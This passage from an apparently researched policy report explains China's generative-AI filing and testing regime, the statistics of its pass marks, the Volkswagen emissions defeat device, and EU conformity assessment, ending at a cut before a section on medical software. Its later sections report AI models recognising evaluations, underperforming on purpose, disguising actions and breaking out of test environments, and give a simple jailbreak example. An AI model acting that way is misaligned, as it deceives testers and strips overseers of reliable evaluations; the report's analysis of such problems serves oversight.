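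Investors still react sharply to any sign of a change. In December 2023 the NPPA published draft rules against rewards for daily log-ins and heavy spending. Games companies' shares fell, at one point losing almost $80 billion in value, according to Fortune (2024). Within days the regulator approved 105 games and declared its full support for the industry, and it reportedly took the draft down in January.

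Companies now rely on the NPPA's monthly lists of approved games, but the regulator issues them by custom and can interrupt them whenever it likes. The NPPA approved no games in October 2022, when many analysts believed that licensing had returned to normal.

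## How a generative AI service is cleared for launch in China

At first, companies in China completed the clearance paperwork for a chatbot after launching it. Within about eighteen months, they had to get clearance before launch, although the wording of the rules had hardly changed. Officials still call the procedure a filing, and scholars disagree about whether it is really a licence.

### How a report became a condition

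The first rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that fills a news feed, ranks search results or suggests products. Han Kun Law Offices list several duties towards users, such as letting them switch off personalised recommendations. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion also had to send the CAC a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment "within 10 working days of providing services".

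The deadline falls after launch, which suggests that officials wanted a record of what was in use. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws the same conclusion from the text of the rules. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 about how the filings worked in practice.

The CAC opened a website for the filings and began publishing a list of them in August 2022. That December, Sheehan and Du (2022) counted the system among the earliest experiments in regulatory tools for AI. They asked whether a regulator could learn anything meaningful from a filing about how an algorithm works. Nobody was yet discussing the system as a way to keep products off the market.

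Rules on "deep synthesis", or software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, followed on 10 January 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute, companies had to watermark AI-generated content and prevent content that harmed the "nation's image". The rules repeated the filing duty and extended it to companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu, for instance, has two filings for its ERNIE model, one as a service provider to the public and one as technical support for business clients.

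The measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and added almost nothing to the existing filing requirements. Article 17 required providers to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. A company that read only the text could have concluded that it was allowed to launch a chatbot first and file within ten working days.

The CAC applied the article differently. It set up a second, much more demanding filing for large generative models, and officials began testing those models before they went online. Chinese lawyers call this the large-model filing, though the CAC does not. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of them told Bit Wise.

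The CAC could do this without a new law because a filing counts only once the CAC accepts it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, has described regulators "withholding their official acceptance of registrations until they felt satisfied" with a model's safety. Officials can therefore ask for changes to a model before they issue its filing number.

### The algorithm filing

A company first identifies itself on the CAC's website by submitting its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, and the number of its website filing or licence. A company without this ordinary internet permit therefore cannot complete the AI filing. The company then describes the algorithm, including the data it uses, its design and the measures that limit its risks. It must also state where in the product users encounter the algorithm,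 how many people use the product each month and how it protects children.

The company assesses the security of its own algorithm, using a template that depends on the type of algorithm. Pi and colleagues found seven of these templates. For a recommendation algorithm, the company has to explain how it keeps the suggestions varied. For software that schedules work, such as assigning orders to couriers, it has to evaluate the software's decisions. A provider of generative AI has to cover the security of the model and its data.

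Officials check these submissions through the online system. Bit Wise's sources considered this filing relatively easy and largely a formality. It may be the only filing a company needs for a recommendation algorithm or a generative product that the public does not use.

### The large-model filing

A public chatbot usually needs the large-model filing as well. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether a company applies for it or waits for the CAC to ask, but they described broadly the same steps:

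1. The company tests its own model and sends its security self-assessment to the cyberspace office of its province. It encloses the service agreement, the list of keywords that the service blocks, a set of test questions and its annotation rules, which are the instructions for people who label training data.
2. It creates test accounts for the provincial office, which can then try the model before the public does.
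3. If the officials are unhappy with the model's behaviour, the company fine-tunes it and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
4. Once the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing. The provincial office announces the result on the messaging service WeChat, and the central CAC adds the service to a national list.

After launch, the company must prominently display in the product the name of the model it relies on and its filing or registration number. The CAC set out this requirement in its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

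The CAC has not published the questions its testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the testers to focus on content, and the 2023 measures require chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values". It is also unclear who does the testing. Some lawyers said the CAC had handed it to outside agencies, which they did not name. Some sources said the provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said these offices only forwarded the documents to Beijing. Practice may have differed between provinces.

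Companies have had firmer guidance since 2025, when a national standard on the security of generative AI services took effect. It covers audits of training data, monitoring of the model's output and the management of risks after launch. Companies can use it to prepare their documents and their own tests. But Pi and colleagues found that the consultations and testing with local officials still had no explicit legal basis. No rule limits how many rounds of changes officials can request.

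### Products built on a filed model

Many companies connect their app to a model that another company has already filed instead of training their own. They usually need only registration, the lighter procedure, which a local cyberspace office handles. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, by the consultancy AppInChina, warns that even a minor AI feature inside a larger app can need registration if the public can use it.

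How fully a service is reviewed depends on whether the company changes the model. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 entries in the Chinese registers. The data separate companies that deploy an existing model unchanged from those that develop one, and a company that fine-tunes a free model counts as a developer. A small company can therefore avoid the full review by leaving the model as it is, but the model then keeps whatever restrictions its original developer trained into it.

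| Procedure | Typical product | Who handles it | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | A video feed, or the generative software behind a chatbot | The CAC, through its website | Check the documents |
| Large-model filing | A public chatbot with its own or a modified model | The provincial office and the central CAC | Read the documents and test the model |
| Registration | An app that calls a filed model directly | The local cyberspace office | Record the app |

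Registration saves officials from testing the same model again for every app that uses it. But an app can make a filed model behave in new ways without changing the model. For example, a developer can instruct it to play a devoted girlfriend, when testers may have examined it only as a general-purpose assistant.

### Registration or licence?

Two scholars disagree about whether this system works as registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported that lawyers had observed that many AI companies merely had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, "instead of obtaining a license before launching public services". Sheehan thought regulators had come to treat registration more like licensing.

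The wording of the rules supports Zhang's reading. The CAC also publishes no refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it was not really possible to fail, since a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again.

The absence of refusals proves little, though, because Chinese game studios received none during the licensing freezes either and still could not release their games. A list of successful filings also does not show how many companies applied, gave up or are still revising their models.

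The technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024. About 45% had completed the filing, so roughly 168 had not. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had completed the filing, more than a hundred other models had not either. Some of those were probably for business customers or still under review, so the share without a filing is not a failure rate. But those models could still include many from companies that wanted to launch and could not.

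The steps before launch provide stronger evidence. Officials get access to the model, can demand changes and can keep it offline if they are dissatisfied. A company that never receives an answer cannot lawfully launch its chatbot, which puts the large-model filing in the same category as product approval. Sheehan is right about this procedure. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing and app registration much better, because officials mostly record what companies submit in those two procedures. The disagreement probably arises partly because people call all three procedures "registration".

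People outside the CAC also talk about approval. In July, Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that Apple's AI features had been cleared and that Apple would reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba to offer them. In October, the state-run China Daily ran the headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

Companies might be better off with a formal licence in one respect, because they could appeal against a refusal. With the large-model filing, a company gets another round of comments instead. This helps a company that has a fixable problem and good contacts with its provincial office, but offers very little to one that believes the officials are wrong.

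### How many services get through

The CAC reports its totals every couple of months. The end-of-2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the end-of-2024 totals. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduce the notices for June and August 2026. The October totals come from the CAC's November notice.

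| Date | Large-model filings accepted | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. So far the pace has been much steadier than that of game licences. Registrations have grown faster than filings, from about 28 a month to 52, as more companies build on models that others have filed.

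The CAC's other register, which is separate from these totals, listed 5,822 algorithms in November 2025. More than 5,000 of them, about 87%, were for generative AI. By the end of that year, officials had accepted only 748 large-model filings and registered 435 applications. The numbers are not directly comparable, because one product can contain several algorithms and a supplier to businesses may not need the second filing. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many generative AI products never went beyond the easy procedure.

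Large companies had the most algorithms on the register. Tencent had 33, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19. DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had two.

### Waiting times

According to Qian, the review usually takes two to five months for a company's own model and two to three months for a product that uses an existing one. A company must finish developing its model before submitting it, so the wait comes after it has paid for training but before it can sell the model.

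Five months is a long wait in this field. If training methods are still improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a rival that starts five months later can reach the same performance with about a third less computation. The wait affects newcomers most, because established developers generally release new versions under an existing entry.

The CAC has known about the problem for some time. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting full reviews to higher-risk models. It had relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because it had too many applications. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs.

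Local officials have also tried to speed up filing. In February 2026 Beijing's city government announced that individual guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in the country. This average depends on when the city starts counting, since a company can spend a long time preparing documents and tests before it submits anything.

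### Paying companies to file

Local governments also pay companies for completing a filing. Qian found that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offered 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The largest rewards exceed the roughly $535,000 that the start-up MiniMax reported spending on rented data centres to train its M1 model. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for an entry on the algorithm register.

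Cities compete for AI companies, and many cite the number of local models as a measure of innovation, so they reward companies for meeting requirements set by another part of the state. The money helps small companies with the cost of complying and gives them a reason to file when they might otherwise have avoided notice.

Rewards for filing models also make the register a poor guide to technical progress. Five provinces account for more than 80% of the models and deployments in Qian's data. They have the most talent and the strongest economies, but they can also afford the largest rewards, and some companies may have filed a model mainly to collect one.

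The rewards could also affect the reviews. A provincial office may have to judge a model from a city that will count its approval as a success, which gives officials a good reason to help the company through and perhaps a reason to be lenient. The central CAC's role should limit any leniency, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

### What the public can see

DeepSeek first appeared on the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before its R1 model made it famous. Few people outside the industry would have learned much from the entry, because the CAC publishes only an algorithm's name, type, company, product, purpose and number. It releases these details in batches as Word documents, which readers have to download and combine. The regulator keeps the self-assessments and test results private.

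Britain's register of government algorithms takes almost the opposite approach. Anyone can search the records and sign up for alerts. Departments have to publish a short summary and a much longer description, covering the tool's data, its risks and the role staff play in its decisions.

Publication alone does not keep the records accurate. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published a record for a tool that grades the risk of future domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the entry, and Pi and colleagues had to learn from another source that the tool was on hold. A House of Lords committee had recommended in 2022 that the register be reviewed regularly, with some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

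The CAC can withhold a number until a company supplies a missing document, a power the British system lacks. But British readers can notice when an assessment is missing, while in China only officials know what a company promised and whether it kept its word. Pi and colleagues could not establish how the CAC verifies the technical details it receives, or whether it has enough capable staff to do so.

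Each entry in the Chinese register contains little information about a model, but researchers have used the entries together to work out which companies are active, where they are and how quickly generative AI has spread. The regulator has far more detail to use for the same purpose.

### The rules of 2026

Formal law has begun to follow the practice. In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the measures on internet information services, the State Council's rules for websites. The draft would require every such service to get approval from the telecoms regulator, including the free sites that now need only a filing. A new section on AI services would forbid companies from forcing users to use AI and from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion.

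The CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules for AI companions in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services, such as virtual partners, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to children.

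A case reported by Chinese media in 2025 illustrates the concern behind these rules. An AI chat app reportedly steered a ten-year-old girl towards sexual conversations and self-harm, even after she gave her age. Such behaviour can develop over weeks of conversation with a particular character, so a test of a general-purpose model might not reveal it.

A provider must submit a safety assessment to its provincial cyberspace office before launching a companion service or adding companion features to an existing one. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists later events that require a new assessment, including a significant change to the service through new technology and growth to 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider must report users' ages, how long they use the service and how it responds to those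 in extreme distress. Provincial offices conduct a written review of the reports every year.

Once a companion app passes a user threshold, its provider has to submit a second assessment, this time based on real use.

The rules for companion services are clearer than the 2022 rules about timing, since they require the assessment before launch. It is less clear whether a company also needs permission to launch. Latham & Watkins describe a duty to submit the report, but no duty to wait for a reply. But app stores must verify that a companion service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. The existing AI filing requirements also still apply, so a company may still have to wait for a filing number.

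On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed the feature that let users build their own AI characters. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed a similar feature on 30 June. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别"野蛮生长" 专家详解大厂"急刹车"后还有哪些难题* (Song and Wen, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the closures to the cost of complying and uncertainty about the rules, especially about when a conversation becomes "emotional".

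Xue expected the effect on AI agents in general to be small, because they have many other uses. The effect on companion services has been considerable so far. One of the 133 generative AI services whose filings the CAC accepted in September and October 2026 was a companion service.

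## What a passed test shows

Before Chinese officials try out a new chatbot, its developer must test it and submit a security self-assessment. Since 1 November 2025, developers have had a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which specifies how many questions to put to the model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so companies are not formally required to follow it. But regulators often use such standards to judge compliance with binding law, according to the business publication China Briefing (2026), and this standard's introduction lists filing among its uses.

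Because the pass marks are public, anyone can calculate how good a model has to be to pass, and how bad it can be and still pass by luck.

### The Chinese test

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the standard as translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks that a model's answers must avoid. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services where mistakes are costly, such as medical information.

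The developer writes the questions itself. Its main question bank must contain at least 2,000, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The developer must update the bank every month. It draws the test questions from the bank at random.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. A polite refusal will usually count, so a model could score well by refusing almost everything. To prevent this, the developer needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, all about the first two groups of risks. The other contains questions it should answer without producing anything forbidden, on delicate subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

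| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, with people judging | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, with software judging | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, with people judging | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
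| Training data, with software judging | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |

Before collecting training data, a developer must sample each source, such as a website, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer must sample the material again after collecting it, then filter all of it before training. These rules are hard to enforce, because officials see the finished model and the paperwork but not the training. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of the 2024 draft, cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could use forbidden data and hide it.

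The developer also grades the answers. It can hire an outside agency instead, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost no developers did. That may have changed. China Briefing reports that agencies now charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) per filing for filing and assessment services.

Some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard for it, along with universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The companies' engineers know what a developer can realistically measure, but the companies benefit from a test they can pass.

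Local officials often expect more than the minimum. Bit Wise found that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

### How much a sample can prove

A model's true rate is the share of acceptable answers it would give if testers could put every relevant question to it. A sample only estimates that rate. If the true rate is 89%, a draw of 1,000 questions will produce 890 acceptable answers on average, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the result varies from one draw to the next, is about ten answers:

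√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

A lucky draw can therefore reach the 900 that the developer needs. The table gives the chance of this for several models.

| True rate | Chance of passing one draw | Chance of passing two independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

The standard requires two draws, one for people to judge and one for software. The last column would apply if the draws were independent. But two random draws of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 will share about half their questions, so the real chance lies between the two columns.

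A developer can also try again. With fresh questions each time, an unchanged model with a true rate of 89% has about an even chance of passing a single draw at least once in four attempts:

1 − 0.83<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.53

If the model has to pass two independent draws in the same attempt, its chance of passing within four attempts falls to about 11%. The standard sets no limit on attempts. An honest developer may adjust the model after each failure, eventually pass by luck, and believe that the last adjustment worked.

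None of this is very alarming by itself, because a model at 89% is hardly worse than one at 90%, and a model at 85% would almost never pass. Using 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 would also help, because the 89% model would then pass less than once in a thousand draws.

The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions. A model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse will reach the 95% mark more than a quarter of the time.

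Marking errors can matter more than luck in the draw. If the judges miss one bad answer in five, a model with a true rate of 87.5% will appear to score 90%, and its chance of passing one draw will rise from about 1% to 53%. Asking more questions would not correct this, because the judges would make the same mistakes on the new answers.

The average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. A bank of 2,000 questions may include only 20 about privacy, so a draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten badly would lose one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would expose the problem, but the developer would need many more questions on each risk for reliable results.

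A model may also pass because its developer trained it on the test questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require different questions for the final test. Training on known weaknesses is sensible, but a model that has learned the right responses to 2,000 questions may still handle the next 2,000 badly. The regulator's own tests are a better check in this respect because the CAC does not publish its questions.

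The check on training data has a different limit. A random sample of 4,000 documents gives a good estimate of how frequent a common problem is, however large the collection, but it is likely to miss a rare one. If one document in 100,000 explained how to make a poison, the sample would contain no such documents 96% of the time, even though a collection of a billion documents would contain 10,000 of them.

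### A million queries a day

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. A model that fails three times in every thousand questions still has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 in a row acceptably:

0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

If a chatbot answers 1,000 test questions without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. A chatbot with a 0.3% failure rate would give 3,000 bad answers a day if it received a million such questions daily. The developer would need about three million questions without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below one in a million.

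Everyday queries touch on the listed risks less often than test questions do, because most people ask about things like homework or dinner. If one query in a hundred touched on a listed risk, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 90%, just enough to pass, would give about 1,000 bad answers per million queries. Some of those would never reach the user, because the pass mark applies to the model's raw output, and companies then screen both what people type and what the model produces.

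The standard relies on single questions and does not require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into misbehaving. People with bad intentions, however, will rephrase a question until the model answers it. In an invented example from Bit Wise, a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, then describes them when the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation. Bit Wise says that Chinese chatbots on sale at the time resisted tricks this simple, but a developer could meet the question-bank requirements without checking whether its chatbot did.

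Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the standard, has said that China's rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming either. According to an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, those rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

The test counts an insult to people from a particular province and a usable plan for a bomb as one failure each, even though a chatbot that produces a thousand such insults a day is a nuisance and a single bomb plan could kill people. Limiting the average failure rate is a reasonable way to control the insults, but it offers little protection against the rare answer that does enormous damage.

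### What the list leaves out

None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system. A developer could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or harm to people's health, but the standard does not require it. Cyberattacks and loss of control fit the test format even less well. Testers can judge whether a paragraph contains discrimination by reading it, but to find out whether a model can break into a network, they have to give the model tools and a network to attack.

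The drafters knew about these dangers. An earlier technical document, from February 2024, told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help to make biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise noticed that the draft standard of May 2024 had dropped this passage, and the final version does not restore it.

Chinese officials have since returned to the subject in other documents. TC260, the committee behind the standard, also publishes a general framework on AI risks. Sheehan and Du found that the framework's second edition, from September 2025, warned that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework proposed keeping material on these weapons out of training data and also discussed loss of human control.

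The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September and goes further on autonomous systems. It warns that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, might attack computer systems while pursuing a legitimate goal, and that serious cases could cause widespread security incidents without warning. The framework is voluntary, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng described it as a benchmark that regulators may follow in managing the risks of AI products.

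The CAC has proposed a mandatory standard for agents under which people could intervene in high-risk operations and shut an agent down in an emergency, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry. Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent" and that binding rules might come too early. A separate TC260 ethics guide makes human control a minimum requirement but states it as a principle and sets no score to reach, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026).

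In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed testing institute, moved closer to actual tests by adding deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. However, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks, and that it was unclear when CAICT would publish results for the rest.

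Chinese policy covers more dangers than it did in 2024, but the standard for filing still lists the same 31 risks. A developer can meet every pass mark in the standard without measuring whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. This gap matters more if companies do only what the rules require. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as "a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own.

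Extending the list would be difficult, and some parts would be harder than others. Testers can check an emergency shutdown by using it. To test whether an AI would help someone build a weapon, they need experts who can judge whether its answers would really be useful, and publishing the questions and answers would be dangerous. A regulator would probably have to keep that part of the test secret, even from most developers.

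### Software that recognised the test

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesel cars with equipment on board to measure their emissions. Both cars had met the American limits in a laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other emitted up to 20 times the limit.

The cause was Volkswagen's engine software. In a laboratory test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software recognised these conditions from signals such as steering position, speed and running time. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, so the car polluted far more there.

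Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars worldwide with software that defeated emissions controls, including cars sold in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015. In Europe, the cars had type approval, which was based on tests of sample cars. American and European law both banned such software, but the official tests could not reveal it. The readings were accurate for a car in a laboratory, but regulators wrongly assumed that the same car would behave similarly on the road.

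The power to withhold approval did eventually help. American regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the discrepancy, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The EU later added road tests to the approval of new models. A fixed test is easy to repeat and fair to every manufacturer, but the software could recognise it because it was predictable.

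A chatbot developer could cheat in much the same way. In China the company creates the accounts that provincial officials use to test its model, so it could connect those accounts to a more cautious version than the one it plans to release. There is no public evidence that any company has done this. Officials could make such cheating harder by opening ordinary accounts after launch, without telling the company, and repeating some of their test questions.

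### AI models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently under test even if nobody intended it to. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the laboratory, but a language model can learn to recognise tests from its training. It learns first from enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and then from many rounds of training that resemble tests. Clues can include a suspiciously tidy scenario or an obvious temptation to misbehave.

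Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use. The written reasoning of some models includes remarks that a situation looks like an evaluation. In several experiments, models also misbehaved more often after researchers made them less inclined to treat a situation as a test. These effects vary between models and tests, so a good result is not necessarily false, but part of it may be a response to the test itself.

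TC260's 2026 framework describes the same problem. It reports that some models, when they detected an evaluation, strategically lowered their performance or disguised what they had done in order to get a better result. Others broke out of their test environments and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. The framework concludes that this behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

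A model can mislead its testers by behaving better in a test than it would in use, as the Volkswagens did. For example, it might refuse to write malicious software during the test but write it after release. It can also mislead them by performing worse than it can on a test of ability, such as whether it can write that software at all. A regulator that approves models because they seem too weak to be dangerous has to worry mostly about this underperformance.

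Testers can build scenarios from real conversations, with personal details removed, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, although finding none does not prove that it has not. For tests of ability, they can train the model further on the task to see whether this reveals hidden skill. All of these methods require much closer access to the model than a test account provides.

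The most direct remedy would be to copy the road test and compare a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. This suits common problems such as insults or privacy breaches, which soon appear even in a small trial release. It works badly for rare and severe dangers. One polluting car on a test drive does little damage, but a regulator can't wait for a real attack to learn whether a model will help the attacker. For those dangers, the regulator has to rely on simulations that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

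## Conformity assessment in the European Union

In the European Union, the maker of regulated software declares that its product meets the law. For riskier products, it also needs a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body. Most regulated software goes on sale without any official having seen it, whereas Chinese officials try out public chatbots before launch.

The EU's conformity assessment system covers toys and pacemakers as well as software, and three EU laws apply it to software in quite different ways. The system needs few civil servants, but it depends on detailed technical standards and qualified assessors, and the EU was short of both in 2026.

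### From legal requirement to CE mark

EU product laws set goals, known as essential requirements, and leave the technical details to others. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, requires products to be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, but it doesn't say how companies should look for them. The EU adopted this approach in 1985, after governments had spent years trying to agree on the technical details of one product after another.

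Three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, turn the goals into detailed instructions at the European Commission's request. Engineers from the companies that will have to comply do much of the drafting. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard. A product that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another method, but must then prove that the method is good enough.

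The maker next carries out the assessment procedure that the law prescribes for its type of product. It compiles a technical file with the design, the risk assessment and the test results, and signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim. Finally, it applies the CE mark itself, since no authority awards it. A software company can put the mark on the declaration or on the product's website, and most buyers cannot tell from the two letters whether anyone outside the company has examined the product.

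### Three procedures

The lightest procedure is internal control, or "module A" in EU terminology. The maker does all the work above by itself.

The second procedure begins with a type examination (module B). A notified body studies the technical design and development of one product, along with the maker's process for handling vulnerabilities, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. The maker then declares that every copy matches the certified type (module C).

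Under full quality assurance (module H), the notified body audits the company's quality system. According to the industry association Eurosmart (2025), it also checks representative products to confirm that staff follow the system, without testing every product. This suits companies with many products or frequent releases. It partly resembles licensing the firm, and shares the weakness that a well-run company can still ship a faulty program.

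Any qualified organisation can apply to become a notified body. In Finland, according to NCSC-FI's *Business opportunities for notified bodies under the CRA*, the national accreditation service first checks the applicant's competence. The cybersecurity authority then decides whether to approve the applicant, enters approved bodies in the Commission's database and monitors their work. A certificate from a body in one member state is valid in all of them, so a manufacturer can choose an assessor anywhere in the EU.

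### The Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full to almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The law sorts these products by risk. The examples in the table come from the law firm CMS.

| Category | Example | Permitted route |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A connected coffee machine or a shopping app | Internal control |
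| Important, class I | A password manager or a home router | Internal control if the maker applies a harmonised standard or an official equivalent; otherwise an outside assessor |
| Important, class II | A firewall | Type examination, full quality assurance or an EU cybersecurity certificate |
| Critical | A smart meter gateway or the chip in a payment card | An EU cybersecurity certificate where the law requires one; until then, the same routes as class II |

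A product's category depends on its core function, and extra features don't change it. An operating system that includes a firewall is still classed as an operating system, which puts it in class I. The Commission described the core function of each important and critical category in a November 2025 regulation, which Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act getting ready for CRA compliance in 2026* calls a key document for companies. Classifying products this way spares makers from meeting several sets of requirements, but it also gives them a reason to describe a security product as something more ordinary.

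Class I makers depend most on the standards bodies. If no standard for password managers exists when the law takes effect, a company cannot approve its own password manager, however secure it is, unless it can use one of the official equivalents. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), four standards for chips and smartcards were nearly complete in June, while many others were only about to go out for public comment. In the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline, more standards are expected by 30 October 2027. That is six weeks before the law applies in full, so a company that has to wait for one of them will have little time to redesign its product.

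The alternative for such a company is a notified body. The rules for designating these bodies took effect on 11 June 2026, but the Commission's database listed no designations under the Act on 8 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies Started* (2026). The text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* requires member states only to "strive to ensure" that there are enough bodies by 11 December 2026, which makes it hard to hold any government to the date.

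Potential assessors have shown interest, with about 300 representatives of assessment organisations attending an event on the Act in April. *Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies* (2026), by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the skills they would need. But every member state plans to rely on accreditation, and accreditors normally work from standards. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, lists the absence of harmonised product standards among the challenges of applying the Act. The Commission has been suggesting substitutes for these standards.

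The missing standards therefore send class I makers to notified bodies that they could otherwise have avoided, and also slow the approval of those bodies. Participants at the June meeting also expected some makers of default products to seek outside assessment voluntarily, perhaps to reassure customers, which would lengthen the queue further.

There is still a year before the deadline, and organisations that already certify radio equipment may be able to adapt quickly. If they don't, a company could be unable to sell a new firewall because no assessor has had time to examine it. The effect on the company would be much like that of China's freezes on game approvals, although nobody would have decided to stop approvals.

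### Medical software

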